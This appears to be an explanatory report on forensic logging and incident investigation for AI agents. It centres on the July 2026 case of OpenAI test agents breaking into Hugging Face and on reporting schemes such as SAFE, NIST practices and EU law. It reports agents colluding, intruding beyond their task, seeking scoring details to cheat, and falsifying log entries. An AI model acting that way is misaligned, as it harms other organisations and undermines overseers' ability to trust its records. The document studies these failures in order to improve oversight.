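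Those logs can be very good, because most of an agent's actions pass through one program, called the harness, where software can record them. The model itself only produces text. The harness gives it instructions, carries out the tool calls it writes and returns the results. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia calls the harness the agent's flight recorder. This slightly overstates what the harness can record. If an agent starts another program, that program's actions may appear only in the logs of the computer it runs on.

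### What the recorder would hold

| Contents | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Instructions | What the developer and user asked for, and whether a web page or email the agent read contained orders of its own |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test, and whether an update came shortly before the accident |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent did, and what information it had at the time |
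| Blocked tool calls | What the agent attempted before a safeguard stopped it |
| Permissions | What the agent could do, and who had allowed it |
| Messages between agents | Whether another agent asked for the action |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before it acted |

Each entry needs a timestamp. The permissions entry should name the account the agent used but leave out the password, which would make the log a target for theft. Reasoning text is the least reliable item, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its output, but it often helps an investigator decide where to look.

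### A log of one cancelled contract

Suppose Rose's robot now has the backup mobile connection that the investigators recommended. A relative who handles her bills asks a software agent to save money. Some months later the wireless network fails again, Rose falls, and the robot cannot call for help. This is the agent's log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Session starts, model version 4.1. The agent may cancel phone contracts without asking |
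| 09:00:02 | User's instruction: cancel any contract Rose isn't using |
| 09:00:20 | Tool call: list contracts. Result: a phone (212 minutes last month) and a data SIM (no data for 90 days) |
| 09:00:31 | Message to the phone company's agent, asking whether anything depends on the data SIM. Reply: no usage on record |
| 09:00:40 | Reasoning text: the SIM is unused, so it is safe to cancel |
| 09:00:44 | Tool call: cancel the data SIM. Result: cancelled from midnight |
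| 09:00:50 | Report to user: one unused contract cancelled |

An investigator could establish that the agent followed its instruction and stayed within its permissions. The list of contracts did not show what the SIM was for, and a backup that has not been needed yet looks the same as an unwanted SIM. The phone company's agent answered a different question from the one it was asked. The relative had little chance of noticing the mistake because the final report did not name the contract.

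The investigator can also use the log to test a possible cause. She can restart the agent from 09:00:20 with the SIM labelled "care robot backup" and count how often it still cancels the contract. But the log doesn't show why the phone company's agent replied as it did, because that agent's records belong to the phone company.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so an agent given the same instructions again may behave differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its report lists this variation as an obstacle to forensic work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 200 runs on average, an investigator who reruns it 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing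 the mistake.

Investigators can rerun a software agent's accident, though, which they can't do with an airliner crash. With an exact copy of the model, they can run it 10,000 times and measure how much each change in its instructions matters. To do this, the developer must have kept the model, and someone must have saved what the websites and other tools returned.

An airliner carries two recorders, but an accident involving software agents may leave hundreds of transcripts, one for each agent, and the cause may lie in the messages the agents exchanged. The evidence may also belong to several companies, which in Rose's case would be the model's developer, the company that sells the agent, the phone company and the robot's manufacturer.

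The developer usually holds the most important part of a software agent's record. A public authority can collect a flight recorder from the wreckage, but an agent's log is on a company's servers from the start. Unlike an aircraft, an agent that can run commands may also be able to edit its own logs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third, from the safety research group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits.

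Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the evidence they had:

| Evidence | Amount | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and files the agents exchanged | More than 70,000 | From the agents' main message board only |
| Transcripts of actions and reasoning text | About 1,300 | No times for individual actions, and small parts missing from most |
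| Conversations with OpenAI's researchers | Nine people | OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way |
| The main model involved | None | Unavailable for tests |

The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. As a result, they substantially revised their report.

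They established from these records that about 1,200 agents, which should have worked separately, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model. Nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reasoning text and messages also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's July account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could pass by cheating. Many had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions demanded. Agents often wrote that attacking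 Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

The investigators checked how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, and that these transcripts covered a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's own report that it had cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

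### What the investigators could not settle

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified a log entry. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they point out that a good enough forgery would be hard to detect from the transcript alone.

The record of messages has a similar weakness. Some agents had gained enough access to change it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any changes affected their findings but could not rule it out. An outside copy of the log's fingerprints, as described for the ethical black box, would have shown whether the log had been changed.

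Timing was a more basic problem, because the transcripts showed only roughly when each agent had started and finished. The investigators had to estimate the other times, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that they could check their method. The investigators never learned why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

Lack of access to the main model was the biggest obstacle to finding the causes. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and barred its own researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would still have joined the attack if it had been given a solvable task or had received no messages from other agents. The impossible tasks probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to measure how much.

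The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous".

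Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in this analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks that will probably change. Reading everything by hand in six days would have been impossible.

### Access by consent

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of it. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how OpenAI planned to fix them. The investigators could therefore establish most of what had happened but only part of why, and could say very little about how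 to prevent it from happening again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning text in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, apart from removals they mark in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

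The investigators write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether a report might put off future invitations.

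Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own report covers the events before and after the attack. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

### Reporting to SAFE

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the purpose is to learn from these reports without blame or enforcement.

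Members would report any case in which an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission or exposes confidential information. They would also report a system that keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. A company could not excuse itself by explaining that the agent had taken the target for a simulation. Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, traces, tool calls and permissions. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

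| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts from pilots and others of things that went wrong. In the United States, a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates accidents and reads flight recorders. SAFE would combine the two roles without the NTSB's power to demand evidence.

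### The US agencies' practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* shows, several of them address problems that arose in METR's investigation:

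| Problem in the July case | Practice |
|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Keep time-stamped logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct actions and reasoning |
| Agents falsified entries | Make sure agents cannot interfere with logs, and make the logs tamper-resistant |
| Main model unavailable | Preserve the model and the environment it ran in, as far as the investigation needs them |
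| A model from the attack analysed the evidence | Have people verify key facts, and cross-check with models from another family |

Preserving models would not necessarily have helped METR, because a company can keep a model in encrypted storage, as OpenAI did, without letting anyone test it.

The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. (The original term is "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current name for AI.) Actions caused by a hacker's hidden instructions do not count, so an investigator would need the agent's full input just to decide whether the definition applies.

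The cancelled SIM would not count either, since the agent was following its instruction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, including any event that caused harm or could have. This definition suits Rose's family better. The agencies' definition is more useful for spotting agents that exceed their limits before anyone gets hurt, so a reporting system probably needs both.

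MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guidance on responding to incidents and may also revise its guidance on managing logs.

### State laws and the AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could file its report on time and still have no usable log a month later. Evidence can disappear even faster, as in the Benavides case, where the car deleted its own copy of the crash file within minutes.

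Matias and Zhang (2026) make a different criticism of New York's law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. The law applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train, but an agent's danger also depends on its tools and on how freely it can act. If someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer, the developer may never learn of an accident. Matias and Zhang want the other companies involved in deploying an agent to have reporting duties too.

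Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires automatic event logs, but only for high-risk systems, which must record events throughout their lives. Developers of these systems and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Six months may be too short. An agent could cancel Rose's backup connection in January, and nobody would notice until the wireless network failed in August. In any case, an agent that manages household bills is unlikely to count as high-risk.

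Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must investigate the incident, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This partly provides the evidence rule that LaRoche finds missing in the American states. But, like the right to an explanation, these duties will have little effect before December 2027.

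Since 2 August 2025, a separate duty has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The duty probably would not cover most of the July attack, because the Act generally excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and the main model was an internal prototype.

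### A transport safety board for AI

In July, METR called on companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the companies' findings. Each company would still have to agree to this.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed in the Guardian in September 2026 that Congress create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. The agency could compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and it could bring in outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena point out that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records after a crash, while all the outsiders known to have examined the July attack had OpenAI's consent.

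Such an agency would solve the access problem better than any of the voluntary schemes. It would need engineers who can read agents' logs, but most of them work for the companies it would investigate. It would also need its own computers and models to analyse evidence on the scale of the July attack. Otherwise it would have to borrow the developer's, as METR did.

### Objections to recording and reporting

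Storing the text is cheap. If the 1,300 transcripts in the July case averaged 10 million tokens, at about four characters each, they would take up 52 gigabytes. Rose's robot would fill that much space with camera frames in ten days. Reading the transcripts costs more than storing them. One person would need more than 300 working years to read them all, which is why METR's team used so much computing in six days. A company can reasonably record everything and pay for close analysis only after an accident or a serious near miss.

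Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI removed some details from METR's report for this reason. Arnold and Llerena propose legally protecting certain confidential information, limiting each investigation to the incident, and giving one agency priority so that a company does not face several inquiries at once. Investigators who read everything can still check the company's account, even if they publish only part of what they read.

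The July transcripts came from a test, but an agent that people use at home reads their emails, bills and medical appointments, and a full log would copy all of it. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the October practices with their privacy duties and data-deletion rules before an incident happens. One solution is to keep the list of tool calls and permissions for a year or more but delete the contents of messages after a few weeks unless someone reports a problem. An investigator could still find the SIM cancellation, though perhaps not the phone company's misleading reply.

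SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that reports its own failure, while aviation offers limited protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* credits the success of NASA's system to its protecting people who report and removing their names before it stores anything. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. This is weak evidence, because companies can easily support reporting before they have anything embarrassing to report. National Law Review recommends that, where appropriate, companies run their investigations under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep the results out of court. Matias and Zhang think New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest reducing the disadvantages of reporting.

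A law could protect the confidential report and leave the original logs available to courts, much as American law does for NTSB investigations. Accident victims would lose no evidence they had before, since the company might not have written the report without the protection. SAFE's members cannot arrange this among themselves, because a private agreement does not bind a court.
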